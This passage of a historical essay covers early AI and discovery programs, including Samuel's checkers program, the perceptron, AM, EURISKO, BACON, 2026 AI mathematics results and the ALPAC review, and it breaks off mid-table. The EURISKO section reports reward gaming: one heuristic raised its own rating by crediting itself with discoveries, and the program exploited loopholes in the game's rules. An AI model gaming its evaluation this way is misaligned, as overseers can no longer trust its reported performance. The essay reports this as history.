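Samuel wrote that a computer could learn to play checkers better than its programmer in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. He had two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, play each other, but their scores did not measure how good the program was because both versions improved. Alpha won only two of the last seven games, even though it was playing its best by then. The evidence of its strength came from the impressions of a few human opponents.

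Samuel also tried having the program simply remember positions and their scores. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played openings very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. He estimated that improving it significantly would take at least 20 times as many positions, or more than a million, and an impractical amount of machine time.

### Where the improvement stopped

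Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that the program soon approached a plateau, though anyone who extrapolated from those 28 games might have expected a champion within months. The program could find good weights for the features on his list but could not invent a feature he had left out. He consulted some of the best players in the world, but they generally could not put what they knew into words.

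He then gave the program a better teacher, a collection of about 250,000 positions from expert games. For each position, the program compared its own ranking of the possible moves with the move in the book. If *L* is the number of alternatives that it ranked below the book move, and *H* the number that it ranked equal or higher, its agreement with the experts is

*C* = (*L* − *H*) ÷ (*L* + *H*).

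A value of 1 means the program always rated the book move highest. Samuel tested the weighted sum alongside a newer method, signature tables, which scored combinations of features instead of adding up their separate effects.

| Book moves studied | *C* with weighted sum | *C* with signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1,272 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10,762 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 90,093 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
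| 173,091 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, and more than 120,000 further moves made no difference. Its score of 0.26 meant that it ranked 63% of the alternatives below the book move. The tables levelled off at 0.48, or 74%. The higher score came from a new idea, first proposed by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. Samuel could estimate how long a training run would take, but not when somebody would think of a better method. He wrote that a program that generated its own features was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

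Meanwhile, the program's reputation had come to exceed its playing strength. In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The checkers programmer Jonathan Schaeffer, in a passage reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, found that Nealey's tournament record did not support this description and showed that he lost through an elementary mistake. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In the mid-1960s the program also lost all eight test games against the world champion, Walter Hellman, and his challenger, Derek Oldbury. Even so, as Schaeffer and Lake describe in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996), many people came to believe that computers had mastered the game, and researchers moved to chess.

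Richard Bellman, who had criticised Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions, made one of his own in 1965. He thought it "safe to predict" that checkers would be completely decidable within ten years, so that a computer could determine the result of perfect play. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced that result in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), 32 years after his deadline. Schaeffer's program Chinook had already become world champion in 1994, when the reigning champion withdrew because of ill health after six draws. Chinook's score was also a weighted sum, of 25 features, but its programmers had chosen the features and weights through long discussions with an expert, so a hand-programmed system reached the top level in checkers before a learning program did.

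### The perceptron and its publicity

Rosenblatt's machine, the perceptron, had a grid of light sensors connected at random to a layer of units that each responded to some pattern of light. An output unit multiplied each unit's signal by a weight, added up the results, and gave one of two answers depending on the total. Learning changed only these weights.

The US Navy, which paid for the work, announced it in July 1958. The Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958) stated that Rosenblatt had proved the concept of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". It predicted that the machine's responses would in time come to stand for squares, triangles, clouds, trees and people. These claims rested on simulations on an IBM 704, since the pilot machine was still about a year from completion. *The New York Times* reported on 8 July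 that the Navy expected the device to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The newspaper also reported that the first machine would cost $100,000 and be finished in about a year.

The demonstration for reporters was much simpler. According to the web page *Mark I Perceptron*, the simulation learned to tell marks on the left from marks on the right in about 50 trials. The finished machine, the Mark I, had 400 sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The laboratory demonstrated it publicly in June 1960, nearly a year later than planned. *Mark I Perceptron* lists perfect accuracy at telling the letter X from the letter E after 20 training images, and 99.8% for squares and circles. These were real achievements for a machine that had not been given a description of the shapes, but telling two shapes apart is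 much easier than recognising people. The Navy had planned the hardware fairly well but had little basis for its expectations of what the machine would learn.

### The learning rule and its guarantee

In the rule's simplest form, each example is a list of numbers **x** with a label *y*, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The weights **w** are a list of the same length and start at zero.

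1. Multiply each number in **x** by its weight and add up the results, which gives **w**·**x**.
2. Answer +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.
3. If the answer is correct, change nothing. If it is wrong, or the total is zero, add *y***x** to the weights.

Suppose a picture has a left cell and a right cell, and is written as a list of three numbers, a constant 1 followed by one number for each cell. A mark on the left is (1, 1, 0) with label +1, and a mark on the right is (1, 0, 1) with label −1. The zero weights give no answer for the left mark, so the rule adds (1, 1, 0) to them. The new weights give +1 for the right mark, which is wrong, so the rule subtracts (1, 0, 1) and gets (0, 1, −1). Both answers are now correct, after two mistakes. This kind of learning still needs human training, because somebody has to supply the labels.

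In 1962 H. D. Block and Albert Novikoff each published a limit on the number of mistakes. It requires that no example is longer than *R*, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. It also requires that some list of weights **u**, of length 1, separates the classes with a margin γ, so that *y*(**u**·**x**) is at least γ for every example. The proof compares two quantities after *k* mistakes:

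- Each correction raises **w**·**u** by at least γ, so **w**·**u** is at least *k*γ.
- Each correction adds at most *R*² to the squared length of **w**, because the rule makes corrections only when **w** gives the wrong answer or none. The length of **w** is therefore at most *R*√*k*.

Since **w**·**u** cannot exceed the length of **w**, *k*γ ≤ *R*√*k*, and therefore

*k* ≤ (*R*/γ)².

If *R* = 1 and the margin γ is 0.1, the perceptron makes at most (1/0.1)² = 100 mistakes, however many examples it sees. If the margin is 0.01, the limit is 10,000. The textbook chapter *The Perceptron Convergence Theorem* notes that the limit does not depend on how many numbers describe each example.

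This bound makes it possible to schedule learning. Suppose a trainer goes repeatedly through 1,000 examples with *R* = 1 and a margin of γ = 0.1, so the machine can make at most 100 mistakes. Training ends with the first pass without a mistake, so it takes at most 101 passes, or 101,000 presentations. At ten presentations a second, that is under three hours. None of the forecasts of intelligent machines had a comparable guarantee. But the trainer has to know the margin in advance, which usually means already knowing a good deal about the answer. The guarantee also covers only the training examples, not new ones, and applies only if a separating line exists.

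### Exclusive-or and *Perceptrons*

For some very simple tasks there is no such line. Exclusive-or is the rule that the answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, and let the machine answer yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is positive, where *b* is the weight on the constant. The four cases require:

- Neither input on, answer no: *b* ≤ 0
- Only the first on, answer yes: *w*₁ + *b* > 0
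- Only the second on, answer yes: *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- Both on, answer no: *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Since *b* is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. So the learning rule never stops correcting the weights. Samuel's weighted sum had the same weakness. It could not represent a feature that was good in one combination and bad in another, which is why signature tables helped.

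A perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it has a unit that detects when both inputs are on. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points such units would have to be connected to as the picture gets larger. They proved that to tell whether the number of lit points is odd, at least one unit must be connected to every point, which on the Mark I means all 400. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, at least one unit must be connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. Minsky and Papert had measured how fast the difficulty of these tasks grew, which neither Dreyfus nor the researchers he criticised had done.

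Minsky and Papert's proofs covered machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A network with two layers can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. The problem was how to train such a network, because the correct answer doesn't specify what the middle units should have done. Samuel had a similar problem in deciding which earlier move deserved credit for a good position. Minsky and Papert had no proof that multilayer networks were useless, only what they called an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile," and they described confirming or rejecting it as an important research problem.

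### Did the book end the funding?

Many accounts attribute the collapse of support for neural networks in the United States to the book *Perceptrons*. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran described a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article, he argued that the "official history", in which the book showed that researchers had to abandon the approach, was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, the school that wrote programs to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. That school had gained its own funding and authority, which the story helped to justify.

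The timing partly supports him. Before 1969, Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved from multilayer networks to other adaptive systems, and the learning-machine group at the Stanford Research Institute had turned to the robot Shakey. Funding was also unequal. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* notes that Olazaran quoted Marvin Denicoff, a Navy research official, on how much more ARPA gave symbolic AI than the Navy gave Rosenblatt. But Olazaran assumed from the start of his thesis that technical superiority cannot explain how a controversy ends, so he could hardly have concluded that the mathematics decided this one. The proofs were correct, and nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. The book probably hastened a decline that had already begun, and it gave sponsors a respectable reason not to reverse it.

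### Training several layers

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, back-propagation, which other researchers had worked out earlier in various forms. It replaces each unit's abrupt yes-or-no output with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the final error. The program works backwards from the output one layer at a time, using calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Networks trained this way can learn exclusive-or, and their middle layers develop features that nobody has programmed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero used such a network to reach a superhuman standard at chess through self-play, given only the rules. This achieved a goal that Samuel had thought distant fifty years before.

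Minsky and Papert's intuition about multilayer networks was therefore wrong, but the 1962 guarantee does not cover such networks. Back-propagation can settle on weights that are better than any similar weights but still perform poorly, and no comparable formula limits the number of mistakes it makes before it succeeds. Researchers now had machines that could learn far more, but they had to find out by experiment how long the learning would take.

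## Programs built to make discoveries

Samuel's program and the perceptron got better at tasks people had set them. Between 1955 and the mid-1980s, other researchers wrote programs meant to discover something, such as a proof, the structure of a molecule, a mathematical concept or a law of nature. These programs are the most direct tests of whether anyone could automate discovery at the time, and of Simon's theory that discovery is a kind of search. Their value as evidence depends on how much the programmers had already done by choosing the starting material and the rules, and on what people did with the output.

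### The Logic Theorist

Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems in propositional logic, which studies how "and", "or", "not" and "implies" combine statements. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three tried geometry first and switched to logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logical axioms. Simon worked through the program's steps by hand on 15 December 1955, and a computer running it produced its first proof on 9 August 1956.

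That first theorem states that if a statement implies its own negation, the statement is false. The proof is short:

1. Start from the axiom that (*p* or *p*) implies *p*.
2. Write "not *p*" wherever *p* appears. The axiom becomes: (not *p* or not *p*) implies not *p*.
3. *Principia* defines "*a* implies *b*" as "not *a* or *b*", so the part in brackets means "*p* implies not *p*". The result is: (*p* implies not *p*) implies not *p*.

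Anyone can check these steps, but finding them requires choosing the right axiom and the right substitution. The program worked backwards from the theorem. It looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that a substitution would turn into the target. If there was none, it looked for a known statement of the form "*A* implies *B*" in which *B* matched the target, and tried to prove *A*. To prove that *A* implies *C*, it could also take a known "*A* implies *B*" and try to prove that *B* implies *C*. Simple tests of similarity between expressions reduced the number of candidates. Finding a proof this way involves guesses that may fail, which is why Newell and Simon wrote that "discovering proofs is not a deductive process".

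The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, according to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. Newell, Shaw and Simon listed the program as a co-author of a short article, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the article.

The better proof was new, and nobody had written it into the program. But Whitehead and Russell had supplied the theorems, in an order that made each one easier to prove from those before it. Propositional logic also turned out not to need heuristics. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed an IBM 704 with a method guaranteed to decide any propositional statement, and the program proved all of the more than 200 propositional theorems in *Principia* within minutes. In *EURISKO* (1983), a report on the second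 of two discovery programs he wrote at Stanford, Douglas Lenat called propositional logic a poor field for automated discovery because few heuristics apply to it and people already know them.

### DENDRAL and Meta-DENDRAL

In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started the DENDRAL project at Stanford. It applied search to a harder problem with practical value in chemistry, identifying the structure of molecules. The program took a molecule's chemical formula and mass spectrum and returned a list of likely structures. An instrument produces the spectrum by breaking molecules into charged fragments and recording how many there are of each mass.

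Many molecular structures can share the same chemical formula. C₂H₆O can be ethanol or dimethyl ether. A saturated hydrocarbon with ten carbon atoms has 75 possible structures, and one with twenty has 366,319. DENDRAL therefore used chemists' rules to infer from the spectrum which groups of atoms the molecule probably contained, and generated only structures that fitted. It then ranked these structures by comparing each one's predicted spectrum with the measured one.

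One rule identified ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with an oxygen attached sits between two other carbon groups. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28, and the molecule tends to break on either side of them. Since either fragment can keep the carbon and oxygen, the masses of the two possible fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. Butanone, a solvent with a mass of 72, gives fragments of 43 and 57:

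43 + 57 = 100 = 72 + 28.

If no pair of peaks in the spectrum fits this pattern, the program can leave out every ketone.

Lenat reports that DENDRAL often found chemical structures missing from refereed articles in which chemists claimed to have listed every structure for a given formula. He classed this as problem solving, not discovery. The distinction is reasonable because chemists had already settled what counted as a possible structure and the program only had to search thoroughly, although some of its results were new to specialists.

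The group developed Meta-DENDRAL in the 1970s to find the rules from the known structures and spectra of a set of molecules. The program worked out which broken bonds could explain each peak. It then started from a very general rule about which bonds break and added details about the neighbouring atoms as long as they improved the fit. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and removed those that predicted peaks absent from the spectra.

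In 1976 Bruce Buchanan and colleagues published Meta-DENDRAL's results in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*, including rules for three families of steroids for which nobody had previously reported any. Alai's complaint that Simon's discovery programs found no new law therefore doesn't apply to Meta-DENDRAL, if a rule about one family of steroids counts as a law. Chemists contributed a great deal by choosing the families, measuring the spectra and supplying a simplified theory of which breaks were worth considering. The program needed an unusual combination of good data, a known theory and a narrow question, which helps explain why similar programs did not quickly follow in other sciences.

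### AM

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), described a program that, unlike the Logic Theorist and DENDRAL, had no definite question to answer. AM was supposed to propose interesting mathematical concepts and plausible conjectures about them, without proving anything. Lenat opened the thesis with George Polya's remark that people could "never build a machine that will draw plausible inferences". Polya was a mathematician who wrote about heuristics and had taught Newell.

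Lenat gave AM 115 simple concepts, such as set, list, equality and deletion, but no numbers. Each was a form with about 25 slots for things like definitions, examples and generalisations, most of them blank. He also supplied about 250 heuristics and an agenda, a list of tasks with the reasons for doing each. The program repeated a cycle:

1. Take the task with the best supporting reasons, for example "find examples of equal lists".
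2. Run the heuristics that apply to it. They may fill in a slot, create a new concept or suggest a conjecture.
3. Add any tasks that the heuristics propose to the agenda.

One of AM's heuristics was that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a weaker test might be more interesting. AM found very few pairs of equal lists, so it weakened "equal" to "the same length". In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) explained that a heuristic called CANONIZE then put lists of the same length into a standard form by replacing every element with the same symbol, T. The lists (*a*, *b*, *c*) and (*x*, *y*, *z*) both became (T, T, T), which can stand for the number three.

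AM went on to addition, multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, and AM found the primes by looking at numbers with the fewest divisors. It also looked at numbers with unusually many divisors, such as 12, which has six when no smaller number has more than four. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers in 1915, but Lenat had not known about them. When AM restricted addition to primes, it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It also conjectured that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

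This refutes Polya's remark, at least for elementary mathematics. Lenat acknowledged that AM had found no mathematics "new-to-Mankind" by itself, though it had inspired a little. He counted a concept as discovered if AM had both defined it and judged it worth investigating. That is a sensible criterion, but people still interpreted the output. Haase points out that Lenat, not the program, named the collections of Ts "Numbers". Readers of a long list of generated concepts also recognise the primes as a triumph because they already know that primes are important. They would have had to work out the importance of unfamiliar concepts themselves.

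### Why AM stopped finding things

As AM moved further from its starting concepts, it produced fewer and fewer good ones. Lenat at first blamed its heuristics, which suited sets but not the fields it later opened up. In 1984, he and John Seely Brown of Xerox instead emphasised the way the program represented its concepts, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*.

AM stored the definition of each concept as a short program in Lisp, McCarthy's programming language, and created new concepts by making small changes to that code. The definition of "a set of sets", for example, was a two-line test that something is a set and that all its elements are sets. If the program replaced "set" with "list", the result tested for a list of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so common mathematical ideas are very short in it, and a small change to one often produces another.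 But new definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and changes to long definitions rarely produced anything useful. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, AM's success looked "much more like a fluke".

Haase, who partly rebuilt the program at MIT, found a more specific fault. CANONIZE recognised only a few fixed kinds of change to a list, such as reordering the elements or adding one. A row of identical Ts had no structure left for it to work on, so it could never take a second step like the one from lists to numbers. He argued that a discovery program must be able to use its own results as material, but this makes the search explode. If a program can combine any two of 115 concepts, it has

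115 × 115 = 13,225

combinations to consider. If it kept all of them, the next round would have about 178 million. Heuristics have to discard nearly everything, and AM's were good at this only near the start.

Outsiders could not easily check any of these explanations. In a critique of AM, Ritchie and Hanna (1984, reprinted in Partridge 1990) wrote that the program's techniques were somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. They described a common fault in AI research, in which a researcher builds a complicated program and writes a theory of how it works, and the program's behaviour then seems to confirm the theory even if the program doesn't match it in detail. Lenat largely accepted the general point. He explained that his thesis sometimes listed a single block of code as several rules, so the program had about 150 rules, some of them very big, rather than 243.

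Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it worked and then stopped. Without such studies, a sponsor could not tell how much further, if at all, the next program would go. The online post *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* announced that both programs had turned up in public archives, so researchers can now compare Lenat's descriptions with the code.

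### EURISKO

Lenat's remedy was EURISKO, a program that could improve its own heuristics. When he conceived it in 1976, he thought he could treat heuristics as one more subject for AM to explore, but it took him about six years to get good results. Each of AM's heuristics consisted of two large blocks of code, a condition and an action, and changing them almost always made the heuristic useless. Lenat gradually divided these blocks into many small, specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Changes then started to produce useful heuristics.

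In one case, EURISKO had used a heuristic successfully many times, so another heuristic proposed generalising it. The original applied only if several conditions were all true. The program replaced "and" with "or", so that any one was enough, but the new version was no more useful. EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition. It gave each rule a limited chance of being obeyed, recorded how well it did, and eventually kept two.

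EURISKO is best known for winning a national tournament of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages, and each ship had about 50 features with roughly ten possible values each, giving about 10⁵⁰ possible designs. A simulated battle took between two and 30 minutes. In the 1,300 hours that EURISKO spent on the problem, it could have run at most 39,000 battles, far too few to find a good design by random trial.

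Lenat entered by hand 146 concepts describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet, simulated a battle, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules for the next design. The most general rule was to choose a nearly extreme value for every feature. Some of its ideas came from accidents. In one battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a small lifeboat that no weapon could hit, so EURISKO started including such a ship in its fleets.

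EURISKO's final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Almost all the other finalists had about twenty large ships. In a typical exchange of fire, an opponent sank about 15 of EURISKO's ships and lost five, so the opponent had no ships left after five exchanges. The fleet won in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the weaknesses EURISKO had exploited, but the program won again in 1982 with very fast ships that had no armour.

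Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the wins and EURISKO 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. About every 12 hours of machine time, or roughly a hundred times over 1,300 hours, he deleted heuristics he considered bad and rewarded those he understood and liked. But the program came up with all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important.

EURISKO mostly discovered loopholes. Under the game's 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. This helped win the game but was of little use to a navy. Similar loopholes appeared inside the program. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible rating because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. Lenat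 eventually found the cause, and he had to prevent the program from changing part of its code.

Results in mathematics were weaker. In about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat concluded that automated discovery worked best in fields that people had hardly explored, where the computer could run its own experiments and useful results were neither too rare nor too common. In his work on three-dimensional computer chips, about one plausible design in 500 was interesting. At one in a billion, he wrote, the task would not have suited the machines of the 1980s. He admitted that he had derived these conditions from the results they were meant to explain. A planner also cannot know in advance how rare useful results will be in an unexplored field.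 In 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into computers by hand.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon's own group tried to automate the discovery of laws in data. Pat Langley began BACON as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1970s, and Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific discovery as problem solving*, set out the theory behind this work. The heart of the program was three heuristics for columns of numbers:

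- If a quantity has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.

These are enough to find Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion. In the table, *D* is a planet's average distance from the sun, taking the earth's as 1, and *P* is its orbital period in years.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
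|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 0.998 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.001 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.457 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.000 |

Distance and period rise together, so the program calculates *D*/*P*. This falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That column rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies them as well:

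(*D*/*P*) × (*D*²/*P*) = *D*³/*P*².

The value in the last column is the same for every planet to within about 0.2%. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law. The programmer has to decide how much variation to ignore, because a program that required exactly equal values would miss the law.

BACON finds Kepler's third law in three steps, while Kepler was already looking for a connection between the planets' distances and periods in 1596 and found this one in 1618. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1992 that the program was so much quicker because people had given it exactly the data it needed. Even the distances in the first column of the table depend on a good deal of theory. Astronomers observe the directions of the planets, and to convert those into distances from the sun they first have to accept,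 with Copernicus, that the planets go round it. Kepler also depended on decades of precise observations by Tycho Brahe, and nobody had told him to ignore a planet's brightness, colour or number of moons. A table with twenty columns instead of two has 190 pairs to compare instead of one, most of them irrelevant.

Langley, Simon, Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow had given a partial answer five years earlier in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987), which presented BACON as a model of only one part of science. Scientists also divide up the work, as Brahe and Kepler did, and finding a law in somebody else's data still counts as a discovery. The group wrote separate programs for some other parts of science, such as working out what chemical substances are made of.

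In 1990 Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were, and asked for a formula connecting the two columns. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close, using search methods similar to BACON's. This is good evidence that the step from table to law takes no special genius. But it also strengthens the objection, because if ordinary people can take this step in a laboratory session, it can't be what kept astronomers from the law for so long. A sponsor who bought a faster BACON would still have had to wait for work like that of Copernicus and Brahe.

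### The mathematical results of 2026

None of these programs led to regular important discoveries, which in mathematics began only in 2026. In February of that year, mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten research-level questions, chosen so that the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

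AI models then began to produce results on famous open problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about when polynomial formulas can undo other polynomial formulas. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* that people had verified the result by the next morning.

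The most systematic count is *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026. It ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, less than the quarter they made up of human results over the past decade.

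These results confirm that people can automate much of mathematical discovery, including work that had defeated the best human specialists. They also go against Lenat's advice to avoid heavily explored fields, since few problems had received more attention. His other main condition, that the computer must be able to test its own ideas, fits mathematics well because programs can check a formal proof step by step.

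The successful systems are large neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of text and earlier problems, without hand-written rules of thumb like the 250 in AM. Their success therefore does not vindicate the methods of the 1970s. They do try possibilities and discard failures, which agrees with Simon's view of discovery as search, but nobody could have worked out how to build them from such a broad view. They also mostly answered questions that people had asked, whereas AM had to decide which concepts were worth having, an ability that a count of solved problems does not measure.

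People still contributed to the ten results that OpenAI released around the start of August, though less than Lenat did to EURISKO's victories. thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that people used the same model to turn its arguments into manuscripts. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding solutions at roughly $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per problem and noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. A sponsor would need that number to plan further discoveries, even if the machine makes them cheaply.

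The results also came about 59 years after the deadline in Simon and Newell's theorem prediction, and their timing was hard to predict from past progress. Fewer than 32 of these problems were resolved in the 34 years to 2025, an average of less than one a year. Anyone extrapolating from that rate would have expected at most one solution in the six months when 32 were solved.

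## Two official reviews: machine translation in 1966 and British AI in 1973

The people who wrote the early discovery programs were also their main judges. A sponsor deciding whether to keep funding research needs an outside opinion, and official bodies twice asked for one in this period. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed machine translation, and the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. Both found that results fell far short of what researchers had promised, and many of the researchers lost their funding.

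### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. According to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004), machine translation has probably never had wider publicity. Léon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the Georgetown side. He had gone to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and come back convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration.

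The program had a dictionary of about 250 words, stems and endings, and only six rules. It translated more than 60 sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, and number codes told the program which to choose. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle":

1. A code on the stem told the program to check the next entry, which was the word's ending.
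2. The ending *-ya* had a code for "coal", and the ending *-a* had a code for "angle".
3. For *ugla*, the program therefore chose "angle". A code on the ending then made it put "of" in front, giving "of angle".

Russian has separate words for coal and angle, and their endings were enough to tell them apart, but reporters were impressed by what they took for a choice between two meanings. The program looked only at neighbouring entries, and none of its sentences contained a negative, a question or a subordinate clause. The reporters' favourite sentences were about politics, law and other general topics. Hutchins concludes that the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically for those sentences.

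Dostert told the *Christian Science Monitor* that "five, perhaps three, years hence", between 1957 and 1959, electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. According to Chemical & Engineering News (1954), he estimated that scientific and technical writing in general might need as many as 100 rules. Another newspaper reported that 100 rules would cover 20,000 words. That vocabulary would be 80 times as large as the demonstration's, with only about 17 times as many rules. The demonstration could not show whether this was realistic, because its six rules were written to fit 60 chosen sentences.

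Georgetown received no official support for more research until June 1956, after Soviet researchers had built a similar system. The grant came through the National Science Foundation, but the money was from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). More than twenty researchers joined the project. Within months they had abandoned the coding method of 1954, and by January 1957 they had split into four groups with rival approaches.

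### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, organised the 1952 conference that converted Dostert. He later surveyed American and British projects under a contract with the US Office of Naval Research, according to the Centre for Computing History's *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*. In a 1960 article he argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable.

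His example was a short story about a boy called John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen. Many languages have different words for a playpen and a writing pen, so a translator has to choose. Bar-Hillel's argument ran as follows:

1. Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence.
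2. The neighbouring words don't settle the matter either, and they might even mislead a program that associates "in the pen" with ink.
3. Readers choose correctly because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
4. A machine would therefore need this knowledge, and similar knowledge about everything else that people write about. Bar-Hillel thought the number of such facts was unlimited, and dismissed the idea of giving a machine a universal encyclopaedia as a fantasy.

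The first three steps explain why six rules, or 100, were not enough. Translations from about 1965 contain the same kind of mistake. One system included "onion/bow" in a list of seeds, because the Russian word *luk* has both meanings. Another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics".

The fourth step is weaker because it assumes that people would have to write the facts down one at a time, and that a program would need all of them before it could translate well. Language models now usually get the right meaning of "pen", having learned from large amounts of text which things fit inside others. Bar-Hillel was right that the programs of 1960 lacked this knowledge, but wrong to conclude that no machine could ever acquire it.

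### How ALPAC measured machine translation

In April 1964 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) began work for the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding machine translation research. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had argued with McCarthy and Minsky about computers in 1961. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two reasons a sponsor might support the research. It might be good science with some relevance to the sponsor's mission, or it might soon make translation cheaper or better. The committee found that sponsors had funded it mainly for the second reason, so it studied the whole business of translation.

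*Language and Machines*, the 1966 report, found no shortage of translators. The US government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. Government agencies spent about $13 million a year on translation, while research on machine translation and related subjects had cost about $20 million over ten years.

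To compare costs, ALPAC imagined an agency with 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian a day, for a total of 11 million words a year.

| Method | Quality | Yearly cost |
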